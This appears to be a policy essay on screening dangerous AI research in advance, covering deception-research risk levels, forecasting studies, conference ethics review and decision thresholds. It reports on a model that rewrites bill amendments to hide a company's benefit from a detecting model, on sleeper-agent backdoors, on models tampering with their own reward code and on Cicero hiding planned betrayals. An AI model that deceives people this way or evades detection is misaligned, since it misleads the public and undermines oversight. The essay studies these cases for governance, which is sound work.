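Starace and colleagues describe a research system, built by Dogra and colleagues, that comes close to being a product for deceiving people. The researchers paired 4,500 real bills from the US Congress with companies that the bills might affect. One language model wrote amendments that secretly favoured a company, and revised the wording when a second model worked out who would benefit. Human judges found 82.6% of the hidden benefits substantial. Dogra and colleagues wanted to understand how models mislead people without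 lying, but a lobbying firm could use their system almost unchanged.

The EU's AI Act prohibits selling or deploying AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so a company could finish developing a deceptive sales agent before the prohibition applied. The proposal by Starace and colleagues would apply earlier, but it does not cover persuasion. They define a system as deceptive if it promotes a claim without acting as though the claim is true, and as persuasive if it promotes the claim and acts as though it is true. An extremely persuasive system could therefore do great harm without being covered by their rules.

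The difference between measuring a dangerous trait and strengthening it also matters when researchers decide what to share. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) summarised the views of more than 100 participants at an AI safety conference. They suggested that developers may have good reason to warn each other when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But they cautioned that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share".

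*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the next year's version, adds deception to the capabilities that evaluators need to assess. It describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest that may be critical within several months. The passage doesn't repeat the 2025 version's caution about sharing. Both versions call for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities, so the caution was about circulating the methods, not developing them.

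Evaluators can't always keep the two activities apart. A test may miss some of a model's abilities, and Casper and Mindermann note that some evaluators therefore examine versions without the usual refusals or make small changes to a model's weights. Those versions are more dangerous than the public ones. A reasonable compromise would be to share the test results widely and the methods for modifying the models more selectively.

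### What a reviewer could check in advance

The most detailed test for judging deception research in advance is the four-level scheme of Starace and colleagues, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A reviewer scores a project from 1 to 4 on five criteria: how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the project's level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

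| Level | Example | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal risk | A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker | Ethics approval and documentation |
| 2, moderate risk | Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy | Isolated code, access logs and limits on published detail |
| 3, high risk | *Sleeper Agents* | Work on detection and mitigation, automatic shut-off and outside review before publication |
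| 4, maximum risk | Dogra and colleagues' lobbying system | Notice to the government, outside security audits and access only for vetted people |

Starace and colleagues ignore researchers' intentions, partly because reviewers can't easily verify them, so safety research can receive the same rating as the lobbying system. They also put a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues at level 4. That study found that models trained on mild forms of cheating, such as flattering the user, sometimes went on to rewrite the code that determined their own reward. The rating is tolerable because level 4 leads to audits and secrecy, not a ban, but it shows that the levels don't separate safety work from products.

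The ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. Starace and colleagues rated every example themselves, including their own project, a deceptive game character that misled its targets almost entirely with true statements. They gave it level 2 because somebody would have to rebuild much of the system to use it outside the game. But they also write that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and elsewhere treat direct transferability as a sign of level 3, so an outside reviewer might have been stricter.

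A simpler test could use a few facts that a research plan normally contains, such as the size of the model. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends extra training on small existing models. A reviewer can check this immediately, though what counts as small has to change as models improve. Researchers could also avoid natural language altogether and use only toy grid worlds, an option raised in the forum post. That would be safer, but it would rule out most of the deception worth studying.

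The plan should also state who will receive the weights and the full method. The Anthropic group assumed that nobody would release its models, while Starace and colleagues would require outside review before level 3 work is published. For containment, their scheme adds isolated code and access logs from level 2, and from level 3 it adds monitoring that can automatically stop an experiment. A careful team could meet these conditions with little extra work.

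Purpose is the most disputed feature. The European Commission's guidelines rely on it to place AI built solely for research on deception outside the AI Act. Starace and colleagues reject it, but their level 3 includes a useful substitute, which requires anyone who creates a deceptive capability to develop ways to detect and counter it at the same time. A reviewer can see whether a plan includes that work, and a company perfecting a manipulative sales agent would have little reason to do it. The rule should require a serious attempt, not success. *Sleeper Agents* mainly found that the standard defences could fail, and a rule requiring success might have kept the team from publishing until it had found one that worked.

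Based on these features, a reviewer could let a team train a small private model to deceive on isolated machines, and ask only for records of the work. The same experiment on a leading model would need a proper review, because the model could no longer be assumed too weak to do harm. The reviewer should refuse or set strict conditions on a plan to make concealment work better on real people if it includes no work on detecting it.

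None of this would have flagged Cicero, which Meta's team trained on a truthful subset of games and wanted to be largely honest. But the system discarded messages that would have revealed hostile plans, so it could talk of cooperation while preparing to attack. Starace and colleagues concede that their test would have missed the project at the planning stage, because nobody had set out to build a deceptive system.

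## How well can experts predict what a line of research will produce?

Meta's team tried to build an honest Diplomacy player, but the result could betray its allies. Anyone reviewing such a plan has to make forecasts, and may need to make three: whether the work will succeed, what success would enable, and whether somebody else would do the work anyway. For the team in the first section, whose model rewrites its own training code, the reviewer would want to know whether each successor will improve on the last, what a careless company could do with the method, and how soon another laboratory would find it. An expert could be good at one of these forecasts and poor at the others.

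### Will it work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of success by asking which of two research ideas would work better. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. Both ideas came from the same published paper, and the winner was the one that did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. The descriptions of the ideas left out the results.

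The team gave 45 pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics such as alignment and reasoning. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. They also didn't agree with one another much. Each specialist sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

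Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it look up earlier papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the pairs the specialists judged and on 77% of a full set of 1,585. Leading models without this training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the system couldn't have remembered the answers.

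The results on the full set are good evidence that a machine can learn to make these forecasts. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the system got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the specialists did. With so few pairs, the specialists' true success rate could easily be 60%. The best specialist on each topic scored 60%, but the team could identify those people only after marking the answers. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right on unpublished ideas, a result that random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

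Later work supports the finding about training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used results from public leaderboards to train a model with only 8 billion parameters. It picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. They left out pairs with very similar scores, so the task was easier than many real choices.

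A reviewer usually cares more about how large an effect will be than about which of two ideas is better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026) asked five current models to predict the exact result of 269 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results, but the share ranged from 39% on one task to 94% on another.

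All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved a score by two standard deviations (twice the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. This may be reasonable, because a forecaster who is unsure should guess closer to the middle. It is still a problem for advance tests, since the results that would worry a regulator are mostly far from the middle. The models also saw the code for each change, which a reviewer reading a proposal wouldn't have. The three strongest models did worse without it.

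AI systems may do better when they can learn as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each model or expert saw the result of one experiment before designing the next. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempt to reach the same score, although the margin of error was wide. The tasks gave quick, clear results, unlike much research, but the comparison still supports approving research in steps.

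These studies tested predictions of success on a known measure, usually over a short period and at small scale. None tested predictions of whether an idea was dangerous. A specialist who can't tell which of two jailbreaks will work probably can't predict whether self-rewriting training will run for one round or fifty, but that is an inference, because nobody in these experiments had to make a similar forecast.

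### Do reviewers agree about harm?

Most of the figures on how reviewers judge harm in AI research come from conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has had an ethics review since 2020. Ordinary reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns, and specialist ethics reviewers then read those papers.

| Year | Papers flagged at NeurIPS | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% |
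| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% |

The 2021 row covers only the main part of the conference. The figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 also include papers about datasets and benchmarks, which reviewers flag much more often.

The share of papers flagged is not very informative unless different reviewers would flag the same ones. The NeurIPS organisers could check this in 2021 because they had sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Committees flagging papers at random would be expected to agree on at most about one, so the flags carried a little information.

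The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 sent some submissions to two committees, mainly to test ordinary review. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers of the 2014 conference got similar results when they sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two committees, which disagreed about a quarter of the time (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

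In 2021, disagreement about which papers to accept was 35% lower than chance would produce, while disagreement about ethics flags was only 11% lower by the same calculation. Both groups of reviewers had the finished paper, including its methods and results.

Some of this inconsistency came from poor instructions, which organisers can fix. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, and a few flagged papers because they disliked how the authors had presented the results. The specialist ethics reviewers agreed more often. When two of them read the same flagged paper, they agreed about three quarters of the time on whether it had an ethical problem, compared with about half expected by chance. In roughly a third of cases, neither saw a problem, so the flag was probably a false positive.

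The organisers also searched for terms such as the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and found several papers that reviewers had missed. The search could find only the kinds of problem somebody had thought to look for, but it shows that a crude check of visible facts can catch what expert readers overlook.

False positives were common the next year too. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference, or in 50 of the 81 about datasets and benchmarks. (Their total of 500 flags differs from the 474 that NeurIPS published a year later.) The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, has one of its ethics chairs take a quick look at most flagged papers before any full review.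 According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), 391 papers were flagged, but this check reduced the number needing a full ethics review to 75, and the committee recommended rejecting four.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how reviewers would handle dangerous AI research. Among the 395 flagged papers in the NeurIPS 2023 main track, reviewers raised discrimination or bias in 122 and inappropriate applications or impact in 76. Reviewers can check some concerns, such as whether people consented to the use of their photographs, without predicting how the research will be used. Trained reviewers applying a narrower test might do better than conference reviewers ticking a checkbox, but they would have less information because they would be working from a plan.

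### Reading the plan instead of the paper

A flag on a finished paper also comes too late to change much. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied 446 flagged papers that were rejected by the ICLR conference or withdrawn, and later made public in another version. They compared the two versions of each paper. In 83% of cases, the paper's authors had either ignored the ethical concern or mainly changed how they wrote about it. In the other 17%, they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's names from the data or adding a safety test.

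Authors often promised more during the original review, when reviewers could still raise their scores, and dropped the promises after the rejection. One author told the team that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Nishi and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of flags, since authors who gave up on a project because of a flag wouldn't appear in the sample. But some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

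In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, recommends that research leaders discuss possible consequences at several points in a project, including when the team is first forming its ideas. The team can still change its plans at that stage, so journals should seldom have to refuse a paper because of its dangers. The amount of scrutiny would depend on the stakes and on how far the work is likely to advance the field.

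That last condition depends on someone being able to predict success, which the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study could not do reliably. The Partnership also acknowledges that a review could create a "false sense of security" if people believe it has found every risk, so it recommends repeating the review as the research develops.

Stanford University has tried early review with money at stake. American universities already have boards that protect the people who take part in experiments, but federal rules tell those boards not to consider the long-range effects of the knowledge that research produces. In 2020 Stanford set up an Ethics and Society Review to consider them for AI projects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

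1. Researchers applying for a grant add a short statement of the main risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it wants to support on their merits.
3. A panel from fields including computer science, philosophy, history and medicine reads those proposals and discusses any problems with the researchers.
4. The panel makes a recommendation to the programme, which has the final decision and releases no money until the process is complete.

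In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about all of the large grants and 29% of the small ones. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

Stanford's 58% is hard to compare with the 17% at ICLR, because the first figure comes from what researchers said about a funder they might apply to again and the second comes from comparing papers. The difference is in the direction the Partnership would expect, and the mechanism is plausible, since a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment. The survey can't show whether the panel identified the right dangers, because a good question from a historian may improve a project even if the harm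 she had in mind would never have happened.

### What will it lead to?

Forecasting consequences is harder for some kinds of research than for others. A new version of gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's parameters in training, is so far from any particular use that the Partnership on AI describes its possible consequences as "combinatorially many". Software that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has a much narrower range of uses, and a reviewer can go through them. Advance tests are harder to apply to self-improvement research because many of the methods that matter most there are more like gradient descent than like the prediction software. The 2017 work on human feedback was a general method of this kind.

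A result can also be dangerous in a way that has little to do with what the researchers set out to study. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. They trained several models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. According to a follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

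The team also trained on secure code, which had no such effect. More surprisingly, insecure code had no such effect either when the training examples presented it as educational. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, and its apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

A reviewer who read the plan for this experiment would naturally have expected a model that writes bad code, and worried that somebody would use it. To predict the real result, the reviewer would have had to guess that a model can generalise from careless or malicious programming to hostility towards people, and that an innocent explanation for the same code would prevent this. As with the mousepox experiment, knowing the project's aim would have helped little in predicting the most important finding.

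The reviewer could still have made a sensible decision, because the plan involved deliberately training a model to do something harmful. That alone would justify the same precautions as for a deliberately deceptive model, whatever the reviewer expected to happen. Reviewers can sometimes judge research by what the researchers plan to do even when they can't predict what it will find. This test would not have flagged the backflipping robot, however, because its trainers planned nothing harmful.

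A ban would not have been a good response to the code experiment either. The result gives attackers an easy way to damage a model's safety training, but companies can also learn from it that a poorly chosen set of programming examples could do the same by accident. A reviewer who had somehow foreseen the finding would have had good reason to let the team go ahead under supervision.

This case shows that a consequence can be hard to foresee, but one case can't show how often that happens. People remember the surprises and forget the many projects that led roughly where everyone expected. The conference and university figures don't measure foresight either, because they record whether reviewers agreed or whether researchers changed their plans, not whether the harms that reviewers feared came about. Measuring it would require writing down predictions for a large number of projects, including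 those nobody flagged, and checking them years later.

### Would somebody else do it anyway?

If another laboratory would make the same discovery a month later, stopping one team delays it by only a month. Researchers often defend risky work this way, as Christiano did for human feedback, so a reviewer needs some way to judge the argument.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this kind of forecast. Six language models read the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The researchers then compared the proposals with what scientists in those fields published in 2026. The models did well at choosing tasks and general methods that scientists went on to pursue, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blind comparison with real papers, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human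 paper, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

If human forecasters are similar, a reviewer could have some confidence that other people will work on self-improving AI next year, but much less that any of them will find this team's method. "Somebody will do it anyway" would then be a better argument against restricting one team's work on a popular research direction than against restricting an unusual project. This conclusion is tentative, because a model's failure to predict an approach doesn't mean that only one team would have thought of it. In science, several laboratories often reach the same idea at about the same time.

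*IdeaTaste* also counts only published work. The companies closest to automating AI research keep much of what they learn to themselves, so a reviewer outside those companies may not know that a rival has already found the method in the proposal. A government reviewer with access to several companies' plans could make this forecast much better than a university committee, because the reviewer would already know part of the answer.

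## How many false alarms and misses would these tests produce?

Even reviewers far better than the ones in those studies would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous research is rare. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, and their statistics apply directly to advance tests:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous projects that reviewers flag.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless projects that they let through.
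- **The share of flags that are correct** is the share of flagged projects that are in fact dangerous. Doctors call it the positive predictive value.

An official who has just received a flag needs to know the share of flags that are correct, which depends on the base rate:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

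*Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates the formula with a liver scan. When 75% of the patients scanned had liver disease, 88% of abnormal results were correct. That figure would fall to 45% if only 25% of patients had the disease.

### An invented example

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% read 10,000 AI research proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. These numbers are invented. The reviewers flag 9 of the 10 dangerous proposals and about 500 (5%) of the 9,990 harmless ones, so under 2% of their flags are correct. A pass is more informative, because only one of the roughly 9,500 proposals that pass is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the review.

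The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used almost the same example to judge whether American security agencies should screen their staff with lie detectors. Its example had 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph more accurate than any real one. Between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed would be innocent, depending on how readily the examiners failed people. A test set to catch 8 of the 10 spies would also flag about 200 innocent people for each spy caught. The invented reviewers do better, with about 55 false alarms for each correct flag.

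The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the examiners' strictness. When police give the same test to suspects, half of whom are guilty, at least 83% of those who fail are guilty. A regulator could therefore get better results by first narrowing the pool of projects to review, for example to those in which agents practise cyberattacks for hours without supervision. However, reviewers would then never see dangerous projects that lack the chosen warning sign.

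A second review also makes flags more accurate. Suppose a new set of reviewers, equally good and fully independent, reads only the flagged proposals, and officials act only on those that both sets flag. About 8 dangerous proposals and 25 harmless ones remain, so about 24% of the remaining flags are correct. But the number of dangerous projects that get through rises from one to about two.

The result still depends heavily on the base rate.

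| Dangerous share of proposals | Correct after one flag | Correct after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A flag that is probably wrong may still justify action if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a project is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and e the share of the harm that a restriction prevents. If officials allow the project, the expected cost is pM. If they restrict it, they lose C when the project is harmless. When it is dangerous, they still suffer the harm that the restriction fails to prevent. Restriction is therefore the cheaper choice when

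(1 − p)C + p(1 − e)M < pM

which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (C + eM)

This is a medical rule with different symbols. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate this threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with eM and H with C gives the rule above.

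If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1% for a restriction that prevents all the harm (e = 1) and about 5% for one that prevents a fifth of it (e = 0.2). In the invented example, a project with one flag has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, so a ban makes sense only if it would prevent more than about 55% of the harm. With two flags, the chance is 24%, and a ban makes sense if it would prevent just over 3% of the harm.

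The next table adds up the costs for all 10,000 proposals, counting one false alarm as 1 and one miss as 100.

| Policy | Ban prevents all the harm | Ban prevents a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ban after one flag | 600 | 1,320 |
| Ban after two flags | 215 | 863 |

If bans work poorly, banning after one flag is worse than having no test. Banning after two flags is the best policy in both columns, but these totals leave out the time spent on reviews. Compared with allowing everything, it lowers the total by 785 in one case and 137 in the other, and it requires about 10,500 reviews. If a team loses a year's work to each false alarm, the average review has to take up less than about four weeks of work in the first case and five days in the second. A slow review of every proposal could easily cancel the whole benefit.

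Pauker and Kassirer also calculated when a doctor should order another test instead of deciding at once. If reviews are free and as accurate as assumed, and a ban is fully effective, officials should ask for another review whenever the chance of danger is between roughly 0.06% and 9%. If a ban prevents only a fifth of the harm, the range is 0.3% to 32%. After a single flag, the chance of danger is 1.8%, so officials should ask for another review in both cases. Two flags justify a fully effective ban, but if the ban would prevent only a fifth of the harm, officials should ask for a third review.

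Less burdensome restrictions require less evidence. Suppose moving an experiment to an isolated machine sets research back a twentieth as much as losing the project would, and prevents a fifth of the harm. The threshold for requiring the move falls to about 0.25%, so one flag is more than enough to justify it.

### What could go wrong with these numbers

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous projects in AI research. According to the National Research Council, the true rate is never known in any kind of screening, although people can put rough limits on it. The FBI, for instance, had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. AI research has no comparable record, and audits would help only slowly. In the invented example, a random audit as large as the 2026 American biology policy allows would have only a one-in-four chance of including the one dangerous project that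 passed screening.

One of Scher's measures for verifying a treaty could also reveal misses. Inspectors would test AI models for improvements that permitted research can't explain, which would suggest that somebody had done restricted work. Scher cautions that the results could only show that an investigation is needed, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic, because specialists predicted research results poorly and two conference committees seldom flagged the same papers. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, two independent reviews would both flag about 4 dangerous projects and 100 harmless ones. Only 3.5% of the projects flagged twice would be dangerous, too few to justify a ban that prevents a fifth of the harm.

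Real reviewers aren't fully independent either. They read the same plan, often have similar training, and may react to the same alarming word. If the second set of reviewers repeated half of the first set's false alarms, 250 harmless projects would be flagged twice, and only about 3% of the double flags would be correct. Reviewers who lack the same knowledge may also miss the same dangers. A second virologist might have overlooked the danger in the mousepox plan for the same reason as the first.

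*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that when someone contests a decision to withhold research findings, a new committee should review it, with at least half its members having had no part in the original decision. That is better than asking the same people again, but a committee on which up to half the members made the original decision is still far from independent. Choosing reviewers from different fields, as Stanford does, might help more.

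Researchers will also adapt to the test. A team that wants to avoid review can describe self-improvement as "automated software maintenance". If half of the dangerous teams disguised their work successfully, reviewers would catch 4 or 5 dangerous projects and still raise 500 false alarms. Under 1% of single flags would be correct, so banning a project after one flag would no longer be worthwhile, even if the ban were fully effective. There is little direct evidence on how often teams would disguise their work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar pattern in academic publishing, where sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while its false alarms continue to affect ordinary ones.

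Work can also move abroad, which lowers e. Many innovations need little computing power, so a team that emigrates might not need to take much with it. If Scher is right that a treaty would cut frontier research by at least 90%, e could be 0.9 or more, provided harm fell in proportion to research. Harm might fall less than that, because the people who continued would be those most willing to break the law. A ban in a single country would probably be less effective, and could even make e negative by moving a project from a careful laboratory to a careless one. In that case, the ban would not be justified however likely the project was to be dangerous.

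M is the hardest number to set. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and a ban is fully effective, the threshold is 0.01%. In the invented example, even the proposals that passed review are slightly above that level. Under the rule, every proposal would then be banned whatever its review found, so there would be no point in reviewing them. People who think AI could cause human extinction may set M even higher.

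False alarms can also do great harm. If reviewers block the work that would have made advanced AI safe, C might be as large as M. Economists haven't agreed on how to value such outcomes. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing extinction. Whether people should use the AI depends on how averse they are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can benefit them. The decision rule can't settle such questions, but it shows how much of a disagreement about a ban comes from M and how much from p or e.

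### Waiting to learn, or learning by doing

The rule also assumes that officials must decide now and for good, but they can often wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed why being able to wait matters when one choice is permanent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model with a piece of land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and by the later date the owner will have learned whether the land is worth more wild or developed. Preserving it now keeps both choices open.

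The benefit of being able to choose after learning is called option value:

option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

D and W are the later benefits of developed and wild land, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the benefit the owner can expect from learning before choosing, and the second is the benefit the owner can expect from choosing now, based only on averages. Option value can't be negative, because an owner who learns something can still make the same choice as before, but it is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* adds that both choices can be irreversible. For example, delaying action on global warming avoids spending money that could not be recovered, but the warming may be permanent.

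Some more invented numbers show how this applies to the team whose model rewrites its own training code. Suppose that publishing the method is worth 10 if it is harmless and does 100 of damage if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now has an expected value of −1, so an official who had to decide for good would refuse, which is worth 0. What the official should do instead depends on how anyone could learn more:

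- **Time alone reveals the answer.** If a year's delay settles the question and reduces the benefit to 9, waiting is worth 8.1, which is 90% of 9.
- **Time reveals nothing.** After a year the official faces the same bad bet, so waiting is worth 0.
- **Only an experiment reveals the answer.** Suppose a small trial does 5 of damage if the method is dangerous, and exposes the danger four times out of five. Running the trial, then publishing if nothing goes wrong, is worth 6.5.

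So option value favours delay if other people's work will answer the question in the meantime, and a small experiment if it won't.

Economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions depending on how society learns about harms and whether it can stop using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and some industries can't give up the technology once they have adopted it. The best policy is to adopt it gradually and speed up only when a disaster looks unlikely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology. If they can stop using it, learning is a reason to adopt it faster. If they can't, the conclusion depends on the regulator's initial view. Learning gives an optimistic regulator who would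 otherwise have allowed full adoption a reason to hold back, and may give a pessimistic one who would have allowed none a reason to allow a little.

Both models describe the spread of a finished technology. Research is more favourable to experiments, because a team can usually stop a small trial on an isolated machine, but nobody can take back a published method. Officials could therefore allow the trial and delay publication, which would give them most of the information at much less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend something similar for new algorithms. Under their proposal, the regulator first decides whether an algorithm needs a trial in a controlled setting, then uses the results to release or withdraw it.

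Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others, but they prove that society can still expect to do at least as well under the cap as if the regulator had used its own information to run the technology directly. This is a good argument for caps that officials revise regularly, like the one in Becker's California bill. It is less useful for judging a new idea, because the model treats technology as a single quantity that grows, and a discovery such as the transformer can arrive all at once. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also warns that regulators often can't know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly,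 or whether it can learn anything.

### Which tests make which mistakes

Nobody appears to have measured the sensitivity or specificity of any advance test for AI research. The table therefore shows only which error is more likely for each test, a false alarm or a miss. Most entries are inferences from the wording of a proposal or from a single case.

| Test | Likelier error | Reason | Type of evidence |
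|---|---|---|---|
| List of named agents, as in the 2012 biology policy | Misses | Mousepox was not on the list | Inference from one earlier case |
| List of harmful outcomes, as in the 2025 biology order | False alarms | NIH suspended nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that its own reviewers had judged safe | Observed in biology; inference for AI |
| Red lines | Misses at the research stage | The 2017 work on human feedback crossed none of them | Inference from one case |
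| Weighing safety against capability | False alarms on safety research | It would probably have flagged the human feedback work, whose net effect people still dispute | Inference from one case |
| Limit on computing power | Misses | About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have fitted on eight H100s | Estimated for published work; inference for future work |
| MIRI's restriction on capability research | False alarms | Scher and colleagues accept that it must be "somewhat broad within AI" | Its proponents' own expectation |
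| Ban on superintelligence by name | Misses until late | A proposal seldom shows where a method will lead | Inference |
| Limits on self-improvement | Both | Some would flag an agent that tunes its own prompts, and some would pass an automated research team if a manager signs off | Inference from the wording |
| Cohen's ban on agents that nobody can safely test | False alarms | Nobody can measure an agent's abilities before training, so a cautious rule has to cover many safe ones | Inference |
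| Flag on deception research | Both | It would flag *Sleeper Agents*, which was safety research, and miss Cicero, which nobody meant to be deceptive | Inference from two cases |
| General ethics review at conferences | Both | Two NeurIPS committees mostly flagged different papers | Observed, for finished papers |

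## Who should have to prove that research is safe or dangerous?

Reviewers will be unsure about many of the projects these tests flag, and what happens to those projects depends on who has the burden of proof.

The burden of proof has three parts: who must produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how strong the evidence must be. Governments can settle each part separately, as American drug regulation shows. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory results and its plan for the trial. It may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency orders it to wait. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe and effective, and must wait until the agency agrees. The company produces the evidence in both cases, but only the trial can go ahead if the agency does nothing.

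Standards of proof reflect which mistake people fear more. In most civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because jailing an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English judge, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. With research that could be catastrophic, failing to restrict a dangerous project is the worse mistake. Under the decision rule in the previous section, an official who thinks it is 100 times as bad as restricting a safe project should impose a fully effective restriction at a 1% chance of danger.

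Suppose that, on the best evidence, the self-rewriting project has a 5% chance of being dangerous. It can go ahead if the government has to show that danger is more likely than not, but not if the team has to show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, a figure some researchers have suggested for the worst AI risks. These two rules lead to opposite decisions for every project whose chance of being dangerous is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2, which probably includes most of the projects anyone would argue about.

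### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free unless shown dangerous | The government | The research goes ahead | Most AI research today |
| Free with notice | The team describes its plan, and the government must find grounds to object | The research normally goes ahead after a short wait | First trials of a new drug |
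| Barred until shown safe | The team | The research doesn't start | Khanna's planned bill, for self-improving models |
| Barred until a public or scientific condition is met | Nobody in particular | The ban continues | MIRI's draft treaty |

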